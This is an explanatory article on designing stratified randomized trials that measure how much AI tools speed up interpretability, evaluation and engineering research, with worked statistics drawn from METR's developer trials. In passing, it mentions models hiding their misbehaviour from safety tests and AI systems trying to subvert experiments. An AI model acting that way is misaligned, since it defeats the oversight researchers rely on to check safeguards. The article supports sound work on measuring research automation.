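# Stratified trials comparing how much AI speeds up different kinds of AI research

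## Why ask whether AI speeds some research tasks more than others

In a stratified trial of AI assistance, people do several kinds of work, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without, and chance decides which, separately for each kind of work. Researchers can then compare how much time AI saves on each kind. The trials discussed here cover three kinds of AI research. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model's internal computations lead to its outputs. Evaluation means building and running tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Machine-learning engineering means writing, debugging and running the code that trains models and carries out experiments.

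Suppose, as an invented example, that AI tools halve the time engineering tasks take and cut the time for interpretability tasks by a tenth. In one year, an engineering team would do what used to take two years, while an interpretability team of the same size would do about thirteen months' worth. After three years, the gap would be more than two and a half years of work at the old pace. The real figures are unknown, since no published trial appears to have randomized the three kinds of work separately.

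People who track the automation of AI research worry about uneven speedups because some of this research makes models stronger and some helps people understand and control them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper led from the policy research organisation GovAI, that automation could speed up both kinds, but perhaps not equally. They argue that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. If a model hides its misbehaviour, for example, researchers struggle to tell whether a new safeguard works. Some forecasters likewise expect AI to speed up safety work later than other work. Chan and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but there is little data to support it, and they say it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams.

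The gap would also matter for proposals to slow AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, discusses an idea from his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would adopt common limits on the strength of their models and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Suppose that, without AI help, a company needs twelve months of engineering to reach the next limit and twelve months of interpretability research to reach the milestone. With the invented time savings above, it would reach the limit after six months and the milestone after nearly eleven. Between the two, it would have to wait almost five months with a stronger model within reach, which would make the commitment harder to keep.

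Company-wide figures do not settle whether AI speeds up some research tasks more than others. In November 2026, the journalists Chan and Huamani reported on an inspection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but cautioned that the acceleration might hold only for well-specified tasks that software can grade. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post that AI is speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

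### What Chan and colleagues recommend

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, ranging from the share of research spending that goes on computing power to the number of times an AI system tries to subvert an experiment. They recommend, among other things, that companies track progress in automating safety research against progress in automating capabilities research, which makes models more able. They consider AI systems' scores on benchmarks of research skill and surveys of staff the most straightforward metrics for this. Companies can also use randomized trials, they say, but these take significantly more effort because an organisation has to recruit skilled participants, who are expensive, set rules for how people and AI work together, and find matching sets of tasks.

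Benchmarks have faults that limit their use for comparing how much AI speeds up different kinds of research. Most existing ones cover software engineering, and Chan and colleagues name interpretability among the areas that still need tests. A company would therefore have far fewer scores for interpretability than for engineering. Benchmarks also score AI systems working alone, usually towards a clear goal, whereas much research starts with an unclear one. *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes existing data, including benchmarks, as insufficient for measuring the automation of AI research.

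Surveys can cover every kind of work at low cost, but people misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their completion times by 20%, but their tasks had taken 19% longer when they could use it. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size, the granularity of its questions and its framing. Errors in people's estimates would cancel out of a comparison between categories if everyone overrated AI by the same factor, but not if interpretability researchers overrate it more or less than engineers do. Finding out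 whether they do requires measured times.

Another objection applies equally to trials and surveys. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the metrics of Chan and colleagues as lagging proxies and asks what value of them would indicate excessive risk. The point about lag is debatable, since Chan and colleagues class benchmarks and trials as leading indicators. The point about thresholds seems right, because they do not say how large a gap between safety and capabilities research should make a company change course. A trial could measure the gap, but someone would still have to decide how to respond to it.

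### What a randomized trial measures

A randomized trial of AI assistance randomly assigns each task to one of two arms, AI allowed or AI not allowed. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers listed real tasks from projects they already contributed to and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated fair coin flip then assigned each task to an arm. In the AI-allowed arm, developers could use any tools they liked, or none, and a task counted in that arm even if the developer ignored the tools. The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than the effect of using it.

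Deciding by coin flip whether developers may use AI on each task makes it possible to measure AI's causal effect on completion time. Each task's completion time can be observed only with AI or without it, never both. If developers chose for themselves, they might use AI on routine tasks and do the awkward ones without it, so the shorter times with AI would partly reflect easier tasks. A coin flip is unrelated to a task's difficulty or anything else that affects completion time, including factors nobody recorded, so over many tasks these factors even out between the two arms. Any remaining difference beyond chance comes from AI. The tasks must be defined before the flip, as they were in the study by Becker and colleagues. Otherwise, a developer who learned that AI was allowed could split a task in two or do a more extensive version of it.

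Two quantities express the result:

$$\text{time ratio} = \frac{\text{typical completion time with AI allowed}}{\text{typical completion time with AI not allowed}}, \qquad \text{speedup} = \frac{1}{\text{time ratio}}$$

A time ratio of 0.5 means that a task takes half the time with AI, which is a speedup of 2. A ratio above 1 means that AI slowed people down. Researchers often report the percentage change in time instead, which is the time ratio minus 1, and call a fall in time a speedup. Becker and colleagues do this too, and acknowledge in a footnote that it is a mild abuse of language, because speedup refers to a rate. The distinction hardly matters for small effects, but a 50% fall in time doubles the speed, and a 90% fall multiplies it by ten.

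A trial gives an estimate, and a second trial on other tasks of the same sort would give a slightly different one. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For completion times, the interval is calculated on a logarithmic scale because the effects multiply, so it extends further above the estimated ratio than below it. The early-2025 trial estimated a time ratio of 1.19, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The result is statistically significant because the interval excludes 1, the value at which AI makes no difference.

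Statistical power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result when a true effect of a certain size exists. Suppose a new trial had the same standard error as the one by Becker and colleagues, about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale if the interval is the usual 95% one. It would almost certainly detect a true time ratio of 0.5, and would detect a ratio of 0.8 about four times in five. It would detect a ratio of 0.9, the invented figure for interpretability, only about one time in four.

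### Why one average, or two trials, will not do

An overall time ratio (time with AI divided by time without it) doesn't show which kinds of research AI speeds up most. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project takes 100 hours of engineering and 100 hours of interpretability without AI, and that the time ratios are 0.5 for engineering and 0.9 for interpretability. With AI the project takes 50 + 90 = 140 hours instead of 200, so the overall ratio is 0.7. It would also be 0.7 if both categories had a ratio of 0.7, or if the two ratios were swapped. The overall ratio also depends on the mix of tasks. With 150 hours of engineering and 50 of interpretability, it falls to 0.6, even though AI's effect on each category hasn't changed.

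Real trials have found that AI helps more with some tasks than others. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an AI agent with administrators who manage the rules for access to company systems. With accuracy held constant, those who had the agent finished 43% faster overall and saved 60% of the time on merging policies. Accuracy improved most on a different task, which involved spotting missing policies. The average would therefore be a poor guide to how much the agent would help with a particular task.

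METR's attempt to repeat its own study is a good reason not to run one trial on engineering this year and another on interpretability next year. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, all working on open-source software as before (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Tasks done | Time ratio (confidence interval) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | February to June 2025 | 1.19 (1.02 to 1.39) | 0.84 |
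| 10 of the same developers | from August 2025 | 0.82 (0.62 to 1.09) | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers | from August 2025 | 0.96 (0.85 to 1.09) | 1.04 |

The early and later trials both covered software development, yet their results were 1.19 and 0.82. If the early trial had covered interpretability instead, a reader would naturally have attributed the difference to the kind of work. Between the trials, the tools had improved and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers also said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR considers the later data unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. The two groups in the later trial, working over the same months, had results of 0.82 and 0.96, though the intervals overlap so much that chance alone could explain the difference. Chan and colleagues warn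 more generally that trial results are difficult to compare over time because human participants differ in skill.

Testing the categories in one trial removes most of these problems. Every category has the same dates, tools, pay and rules, and people with the necessary skills can work in more than one. The quantity of interest is then the category difference, which is the time ratio in one category divided by the time ratio in another. Anything that multiplies both ratios by the same factor cancels out.

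Selective submission of tasks can still bias a comparison between categories. If participants hold back the engineering tasks on which AI would help most but submit all of their interpretability tasks, the engineering time ratio comes out too high and the gap between the categories too small. One developer in METR's second trial admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer twenty. Researchers running a trial of several categories need to consider whether participants do this equally in all of them.

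### Kinds of work and the safety label

Interpretability, evaluation and engineering do not divide neatly into safety and capabilities research, although companies sometimes sort them that way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of September 2026, includes a count of how the company divides its computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what Anthropic treats as safety work. By that count, safety took about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without much computation.

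Evaluation, engineering and interpretability can each serve both safety and capabilities. A company tests for deceptive behaviour before it releases a model, and also runs weekly benchmarks to see which training changes made the model stronger. Engineers build larger training runs as well as the monitoring systems that catch misbehaving AI agents. Even interpretability, the closest of the three to pure safety work, can produce findings that improve a model's performance.

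Suppose AI cuts the time for engineering tasks to 0.5 of what they take without it, and the time for interpretability tasks to 0.9. AI then speeds up engineering 1.8 times as much as interpretability (0.9/0.5). Now compare a capabilities project that is all engineering with a safety project whose hours without AI are split equally between engineering and interpretability. The safety project's time ratio is 0.7, so AI speeds up the capabilities project only 1.4 times as much (0.7/0.5). A trial that compares task categories therefore can't by itself show how much more AI speeds up capabilities than safety, because that also depends on how each project divides its hours, which the trial doesn't measure.

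The slow half of the safety project also limits how much the whole project gains from faster engineering. Even if engineering took no time, 45 of the original 100 hours would remain, so the speedup could never exceed about 2.2. This is Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into it when human code review became the constraint. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per day does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Using his own models, he still estimates that researchers' output has more than doubled, though some of his colleagues dispute this.

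A trial therefore has to classify tasks by what the person does. Someone on a safety team who repairs a broken data pipeline is doing engineering, whoever benefits from the repair.

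## Defining task categories and randomizing within them

### Working definitions

Before researchers can classify tasks by what the person does, they need definitions that two people would apply in the same way. Example tasks help to pin down the three categories:

| Category | Example tasks |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the internal features that become active when a model refuses a request; test whether switching them off stops the refusals |
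| Evaluation | Write fifty questions for a test of research skill; find out whether an automatic grader agrees with human graders |
| Machine-learning engineering | Fix a data loader that skips files; cut the memory that a training run uses; move a script to a new computing cluster |

An engineering task is finished when the code does what it should, which someone can usually specify beforehand. Interpretability and evaluation tasks end in an answer about a model. Making an existing test run on more machines is therefore an engineering task.

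Much interpretability work also involves coding. A project on why a model refuses requests might begin with a week of building a pipeline to record the model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce. It is best to split such a project before anyone labels it. Building the pipeline becomes an engineering task and studying the activations becomes an interpretability task, each with its own forecast and assignment. Developers in Becker and colleagues' trial had to break up issues that would take more than two hours, which shows that participants will do this splitting.

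Some tasks can't be split because the researcher moves between code and results every few minutes. Raters can label these by whichever kind of work takes up most of the forecast hours without AI. They should not use the hours actually worked, because AI changes them. For example, a task might take six hours of pipeline code and four hours of analysis without AI. With invented time ratios of 0.5 for engineering and 0.9 for interpretability, it would take 3 hours of code and 3.6 hours of analysis with AI. If raters used the hours worked, they would label it engineering in the arm without AI and interpretability in the arm with AI.

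Raters can mark a task as mixed if neither kind of work reaches, say, 60% of its forecast hours. Mixed tasks are still randomized and count towards the overall time ratio, but not towards the comparison between categories. That comparison then applies only to fairly clear cases, and the more tasks are marked as mixed, the less of real research it covers.

A second label, for the stage of the work, takes little effort to add and could help explain a gap in speedup between categories. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and all four stages occur in each category. The researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) considered engineering tasks easier to automate than generating ideas. If they were right, and interpretability tasks involve more hypothesis generation, AI could help less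 with interpretability for that reason alone. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which published Owen's interviews, released a first version of a much finer taxonomy, with six categories and more than sixty tasks. Its task descriptions could be a starting point for a labelling guide. Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, but these ratings are its own judgements, and raters in a trial are better off not seeing them.

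### Labelling without knowing the assignment

The simplest way to keep raters from knowing a task's arm is to have them label the task before it is randomized. In Becker and colleagues' trial, the developers marked each of their issues as a bug fix, new feature, exploration or refactor, and rated their own experience with that type of task, before METR assigned the issue to an arm. Participants know their tasks best, but one may label as "evaluation" what another would label as "engineering". Outside raters working from written descriptions will at least apply the same definitions to everyone.

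Labelling finished work is riskier, because AI may change what people produce. Becker and colleagues found that developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. A rater looking at the final files could easily label more of the AI-allowed tasks as engineering. The engineering category would then contain different kinds of tasks in each arm, and comparing the arms would no longer be a randomized comparison. This can produce an apparent difference in AI speedup between categories where none exists.

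Two raters should label every task independently, so that the researchers can see how well the definitions work. Suppose they label 100 tasks as follows:

| | Rater B: interpretability | Rater B: evaluation | Rater B: engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: interpretability | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater A: evaluation | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Rater A: engineering | 2 | 4 | 34 |

They agree on 24 + 22 + 34 = 80 tasks. Some of that agreement would occur even if they guessed. Rater A uses the three labels for 30%, 30% and 40% of tasks and rater B for 28%, 29% and 43%, so guessing at those rates would produce agreement on about 34%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

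$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.34}{1 - 0.34} \approx 0.70$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table is as useful as kappa because it shows that half of the disagreements are between evaluation and engineering. The researchers could define that boundary more precisely using a practice set of tasks before the trial starts, and have a third rater settle any remaining disagreements.

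### How wrong labels shrink the gap

Take two categories, A and B, and let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the logarithms of their true time ratios. Suppose that a share $a$ of the tasks labelled A really belong to B, and a share $b$ of those labelled B really belong to A. Each measured effect is then a mixture of the two true ones, and the gap between them is

$$\big[(1-a)\,\theta_A + a\,\theta_B\big] - \big[(1-b)\,\theta_B + b\,\theta_A\big] = (1 - a - b)(\theta_A - \theta_B).$$

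If 15% of the tasks under each of two labels belong to the other category, the measured gap between the categories is 1 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 70% of the true gap on the logarithmic scale. With true time ratios of 0.5 for engineering and 0.9 for interpretability, the trial would tend to find about 0.55 and 0.82. The ratio between the two categories would then appear to be 1.5 instead of 1.8, and detecting this smaller gap would take about twice as many tasks.

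Kappa gives a rough idea of how much shrinkage to expect. If two categories are equally common and two raters each independently mislabel 15% of tasks, they will agree on 74.5% of tasks, which is a kappa of 0.49. The square root of kappa, 0.7, equals the shrinkage factor, and under these assumptions this holds for any error rate below one half. Taking the majority label of three such raters cuts the error rate to about 6% and preserves 88% of the gap. If the raters tend to make the same mistakes, though, kappa will be too high and a third rater will add little.

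The formula assumes that mislabelled tasks are typical of their true category. Raters will mostly disagree about borderline tasks, and if AI helps those by an intermediate amount, the measured gap shrinks less than the formula predicts. When AI helps both categories equally, labelling errors made before assignment can't create a difference, because $\theta_A - \theta_B$ is zero. A trial with careless but blind labelling is therefore more likely to miss a real gap than to find a false one.

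### Shuffling within blocks

In stratified randomization, the researchers randomize separately inside each category. They usually do this with blocks, small groups of tasks in which a fixed number go to each arm. The method is routine in medicine. Zhang and Ma (2023), in *Interaction tests with covariate-adaptive randomization*, cite a survey of 298 trials in leading medical journals, of which more than 80% used stratification or a related method of balancing the arms. For research tasks the procedure could go like this:

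1. Each researcher lists the tasks planned for the next few weeks, with a description of each and a forecast of how long it would take without AI.
2. Raters label the tasks by category.
3. A statistician puts the tasks of each category into a stratum of their own, or into finer strata such as one for each category and researcher. The statistician then sorts each stratum by forecast length and cuts it into blocks of, say, four.
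4. A program shuffles two "AI allowed" and two "AI not allowed" labels within each block. There are six possible orders, all equally likely, so every task has an even chance of either arm.
5. The program stores the full list, and only then do the researchers learn their assignments.

One researcher's batch of twelve tasks might come out as follows:

| Block | Forecast hours without AI | Assignment after the shuffle |
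|---|---|---|
| Engineering, shorter tasks | 1, 1.5, 2, 2 | AI, no AI, no AI, AI |
| Engineering, longer tasks | 3, 4, 4, 6 | no AI, AI, AI, no AI |
| Interpretability | 2, 3, 5, 6 | no AI, AI, no AI, AI |

Each arm gets four engineering tasks and two interpretability tasks, with 20 forecast hours in the AI arm and 19.5 in the other. The task counts will match on every shuffle, and the forecast hours will vary within limits because a long task can swap only with others in its own block.

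If a coin flip assigns each task, the two arms can end up with very different numbers of tasks. In a category of 20 tasks, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14–6 is about 11.5%. The variance of the estimated effect is proportional to $1/n_1 + 1/n_0$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of tasks in the two arms. This sum is 1/14 + 1/6 = 0.238 for a 14–6 split and 0.2 for a 10–10 split, so the 14–6 split has a 19% higher variance and a 9% higher standard error. With three categories of 20 tasks, the chance that at least one has a split at least that uneven is about 31%.

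Even so, assigning tasks by coin flip works fairly well on average. With 20 tasks, the average variance is only about 6% higher than with an even split, which is like losing one task. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without, which raised the variance by only about 1%. Imbalance matters more in small groups. One of their developers finished 12 issues with AI allowed and 5 without, and another finished 9 and 2. An estimate from the second developer's issues alone would have about 68% higher variance than with an even split. A category with few tasks could end up just as uneven by chance.

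Randomizing within blocks of similar forecast length also prevents one arm from getting the harder tasks. In Becker and colleagues' data, the AI-allowed issues had an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. This difference could easily have arisen by chance, but it contributed to a raw gap of 34% in average completion times, which fell to the published 19% once the analysis adjusted for the forecasts.

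### What regression can do instead

Becker and colleagues made that correction by regressing the logarithm of completion time on the task's arm and the logarithm of its forecast, so the estimated effect of AI compares tasks of similar expected length. Because developers made the forecasts before assignment, the adjustment introduces no bias. In the no-AI arm, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59. If it were the same on the logarithmic scale, the forecasts would account for about 0.59² = 35% of the variance. Blocking on forecast length removes much the same variance, so a trial that has good forecasts and plans to use them in the analysis gains little from also blocking on them. Blocking by category is still worth doing in a small trial, because regression does not make up for an uneven number of tasks in the two arms.

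### Too many strata

Every extra variable multiplies the number of strata. With three categories, 16 researchers and two lengths of task, there are 96 strata. If the trial had 246 tasks, the number developers completed in METR's first trial, each stratum would have an average of 2.6, so most blocks of four would never fill. When only two places in a block of four are taken, both tasks land in the same arm a third of the time, compared with half the time for coin flips. When only one is taken, the assignment is a coin flip.

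METR ran into this problem when Becker and colleagues randomized 25 early issues in blocks to increase the trial's statistical power. The developers' lists were too short for this, so they switched to a simulated coin flip for the rest. They kept the 25 issues in the analysis, and excluding them gives a slowdown of 20%, almost the same as the main result. The instructions had asked each developer for at least ten issues, and developers completed about 15 each on average. With three categories, that would be about five issues per category for each person, and fewer in any one batch. A trial of several categories with lists this short would do better to form blocks from several researchers' tasks and account for differences between people in the analysis.

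Two other methods suit short lists. In minimization, which Zhang and Ma trace to Pocock and Simon, the program keeps running totals for each category, each researcher and each length of task. It gives each new task a high chance of going to whichever arm brings the totals closer to balance. Because it balances these totals rather than every combination of variables, it can handle far more variables. In rerandomization, the program reshuffles the whole batch until the arms differ by less than a preset amount on measures such as total forecast hours. Branson, Li and Ding (2022), in *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Rerandomization*, note that this method handles continuous measures naturally, while it is unclear how to form blocks from many of them.

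Rerandomization usually increases power, but Branson and colleagues found that it can reduce power when the true effect is very small. When AI helps some tasks more than others, the standard formula overstates the variance of the estimate. The overstatement is the same size with or without rerandomization, but rerandomization reduces the true variance, so the overstatement becomes proportionally larger and makes the test too cautious.

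Zhang and Ma found a similar problem with fine strata. If researchers stratify by other variables as well as category, the usual test for a difference between categories tends to produce fewer false positives than its stated rate, and it misses more real differences. Researchers can avoid the problem by stratifying only by category or by using a test that takes the strata into account.

### When participants can guess the next assignment

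Assignments in small blocks are easy to predict if participants submit tasks one at a time. In a block of two, a participant who has seen the first assignment knows the second. On average, someone who knows the design can predict with certainty half of all assignments with blocks of two, a third with blocks of four and a quarter with blocks of six.

Suppose that a researcher working with blocks of four picks a task half as long as usual whenever the next assignment is certain to be "AI not allowed". A third of the no-AI tasks would then be unusually short, which would lower the typical no-AI time to 79% of its correct value. A true time ratio of 0.8 would appear as about 1, as if AI made no difference. Adjusting for forecasts would correct part of the error, because the short tasks would have short forecasts. If the researcher did this only with engineering tasks, the comparison between categories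 would also be wrong.

Batch submission prevents participants from guessing upcoming assignments, whereas varying the block size only makes guessing harder. Participants submit a full list of tasks, with descriptions, labels and forecasts, before they see any assignments. They then cannot match tasks to arms, so the blocks can be as small as two. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers submitted their lists, METR assigned the issues to the two arms, and the developers received their assignments at a kickoff meeting.

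Batches have drawbacks too. Participants still know that they will do about half of their tasks without AI, so they can leave out any task they would hate to do by hand, as many did in METR's second trial. They also choose the order of work after seeing the assignments. Becker and colleagues note that a developer might do the no-AI issues first, while fresh, which would make AI look worse than it is. They heard no reports of this but couldn't rule it out. A program could also randomize the order, though this would make the trial somewhat less realistic.

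Unfinished tasks are another concern. Developers in the first trial committed to completing every assigned issue, but three left 7 no-AI issues undone and four left 6 AI-allowed issues undone. They also dropped 24 issues on purpose, most often because the work proved too hard. Dropout was roughly even between the arms, and METR found a similar slowdown among developers who had none. In the second trial, METR reports that some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Batch submission does not prevent this, so researchers need to record every task on the list and report how many in each category and arm were never finished.

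Long task lists may also suit research less well than software maintenance, because an interpretability researcher's tasks for next week often depend on the results of this week's experiment. Shorter batches would follow the work more closely but leave fewer tasks to fill the blocks, so pooling researchers within each category becomes more important.

Each batch should contain tasks from every category, so that a new AI model released during the trial affects every category. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. The difficulties the interviewees described included changes to the AI model during a study.

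### Equal or proportional numbers

The researchers also have to decide how many tasks each category should have. They can take tasks in proportion to how often they occur in the organisation's work, or take the same number from each category. Suppose a trial has room for 240 tasks and that, in an invented example, the usual mix is 150 engineering, 60 evaluation and 30 interpretability. If completion times are equally variable in every category, the variance of each pairwise comparison is proportional to the sum of one over each category's number of tasks:

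| Comparison | Proportional (150, 60, 30) | Equal (80, 80, 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and evaluation | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Engineering and interpretability | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Evaluation and interpretability | 0.050 | 0.025 |

Equal numbers make the first comparison slightly less precise and the other two much more precise, so they are the better choice for a trial meant to compare categories. However, they make the overall time ratio harder to estimate. The researchers have to weight each category by its share of the real work, and the variance of the weighted average is about 40% higher than with proportional numbers. If one category's times vary more than the others', it should get more than an equal share.

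If few interpretability researchers are available, the organisers may not be able to get equal numbers of tasks in each category. They could then write a standard set of tasks for each category, with as many as the design calls for. METR is considering fixed tasks as one alternative, since participants can't hold back tasks they didn't choose. Paskov and colleagues also include standard task libraries among the solutions they collected, but several of their interviewees worried that experimental tasks may not be realistic enough. Real interpretability work often involves deciding what to look at, and much of that is already decided in a task with written instructions.

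### Randomizing tasks or people

All of the designs so far randomize tasks, so each person works with AI on some and without it on others. The alternative is to randomize people, with each participant using AI for everything or for nothing. METR considered this for its next study. It expects the change to partly reduce the problem of withheld tasks, since nobody has to fear that a particular task will be assigned to the no-AI condition. It also expects lower statistical power and more people refusing to take part, because half of the participants would have to give up AI for the whole study.

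Randomizing people instead of tasks reduces statistical power because one person's tasks resemble each other. If $m$ is the number of tasks per person and $\rho$ is the share of the variance in log completion times that comes from differences between people, randomizing people multiplies the variance of the overall effect by roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 people doing 12 tasks each and $\rho = 0.2$, the factor is 3.2, so the 240 tasks provide as much information as 75 independent ones. Good forecasts of completion times reduce this factor. Becker and colleagues found that, after accounting for forecasts, knowing which developer did a task explained very little of the remaining variation. If $\rho$ were 0.05 in the example above, the factor would be 1.55.

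The loss is even smaller for the difference between categories, as long as each participant works in every category. Someone who is 20% slower than average is slower on both engineering and interpretability, so the difference between their two categories is unaffected. The same is true of someone who benefits unusually from AI on everything. A trial that randomizes people may therefore measure the gap between categories quite well even when its estimate of the overall speedup is poor.

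If interpretability researchers do only interpretability tasks and engineers do only engineering, individual differences no longer cancel out in comparisons between categories. One category could then show a larger speedup because the people working in it use AI better, and randomizing tasks would not fix that. A trial therefore needs some people who do more than one kind of work, and it should compare the categories within each of those people as well as across everyone.

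Randomizing people instead of tasks keeps the two arms apart. When one person works in both, code that an AI wrote for an engineering task can end up in an interpretability task meant to be done without AI. Time is also harder to attribute to each task. In METR's second trial, developers often worked on something unrelated while an AI agent was running, and some found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. Under either design, people can use AI when they are not supposed to. Becker and colleagues found 3 cases in 54 screen recordings of no-AI issues, and they removed one developer from the study for widespread cheating. Keeping a group of researchers away from AI for months would probably be harder than keeping them away from it for one task. To improve compliance, METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

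## Testing whether speedups differ between categories

### The interaction model

Once every task has a category, an arm and a completion time, researchers can estimate AI's effect in each category and test whether the effects differ. The regression that Becker and colleagues used for their overall result is a good starting point. For task $i$, let $T_i$ be the completion time, $F_i$ the forecast time without AI, and $\text{AI}_i$ equal 1 if AI is allowed and 0 if not:

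$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is the part of the log time that the arm and the forecast don't explain. Adding $\beta$ to the logarithm of the time multiplies the time by $e^\beta$, so $e^\beta$ is the time ratio. The published ratio of 1.19 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.17.

This model has a single AI effect for all tasks. To let the effect vary, take engineering as the baseline, let $V_i$ equal 1 for evaluation tasks and $P_i$ equal 1 for interpretability tasks, and add four terms:

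$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \gamma_V V_i + \gamma_P P_i + \lambda_V(\text{AI}_i \times V_i) + \lambda_P(\text{AI}_i \times P_i) + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Becker and colleagues fitted a model of this form, with one yes-or-no characteristic in place of the categories, to compare subgroups such as developers with and without experience of a particular AI code editor. The coefficients have these meanings:

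| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $e^{\beta}$ | Time ratio in engineering |
| $e^{\beta+\lambda_P}$ | Time ratio in interpretability |
| $e^{\lambda_P}$ | Category difference: the interpretability time ratio divided by the engineering one |
| $e^{\gamma_P}$ | Without AI, how many times as long an interpretability task takes as an engineering task with the same forecast |

The evaluation terms work the same way. Suppose, leaving forecasts aside, that AI cuts a typical engineering task from 4 hours to 2 and a typical interpretability task from 10 hours to 6. Then $\beta = \log 2 - \log 4 = -0.69$ and $\beta + \lambda_P = \log 6 - \log 10 = -0.51$, so $\lambda_P = 0.18$. The category difference is $e^{0.18} = 1.2$, which is the fraction of the original time that the interpretability task takes with AI (0.6) divided by the same fraction for the engineering task (0.5).

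The model needs the $\gamma$ terms even though the trial isn't meant to find out which category takes longer. Suppose AI has no effect and interpretability tasks overrun their forecasts by 50% in both arms. Without $\gamma_P$, only $\lambda_P$ can absorb the overrun, and the analysis would produce a category difference of 1.5. With $\gamma_P$ in the model, that term absorbs the overrun, so participants can be worse at forecasting one kind of work than another without biasing the comparison.

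### A confidence interval for the category difference

Regression software gives an estimate and a standard error for $\lambda_P$. The 95% interval for the category difference is then $\exp(\hat\lambda_P \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE})$. The standard error depends on the uncertainty in both categories:

$$\text{SE}(\hat\lambda_P) = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{int}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{eng}}^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}}$$

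Here $\text{SE}_{\text{int}}$ and $\text{SE}_{\text{eng}}$ are the standard errors of the two log time ratios, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if chance tends to push both estimates the same way. If the two estimates are independent, the covariance is zero and can be left out. *Epidemiology of Rounding Error* gives this simpler formula for comparing two relative effects, and a reader can apply it to published results without the data.

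If METR's published intervals are 95% intervals, the standard errors for returning and new developers in its second trial are about 0.144 and 0.063 on the log scale. The ratio between the two groups is 0.96/0.82 = 1.17, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.59, which easily includes 1.

### Significant in one category but not in another

These results are from an invented trial, with a standard error of 0.14 for the log time ratio in each category. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from 1 if the true value were 1.

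| | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering time ratio | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Interpretability time ratio | 0.85 | 0.65 to 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Category difference | 1.21 | 0.82 to 1.79 | 0.33 |

Only the third row compares the categories, and it is compatible with AI helping interpretability somewhat more, with no difference, and with AI speeding up engineering almost 1.8 times as much. The first two rows do not show that AI speeds up engineering but not interpretability, because a non-significant result is not evidence of a ratio of 1. The interval for interpretability contains 0.70, the ratio found for engineering.

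Even very different p-values can come from the same true effect. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, considers two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and the second no evidence. The first estimate is 2.81 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.28. The standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as that of either estimate, so the difference is only 1.1 times its standard error.

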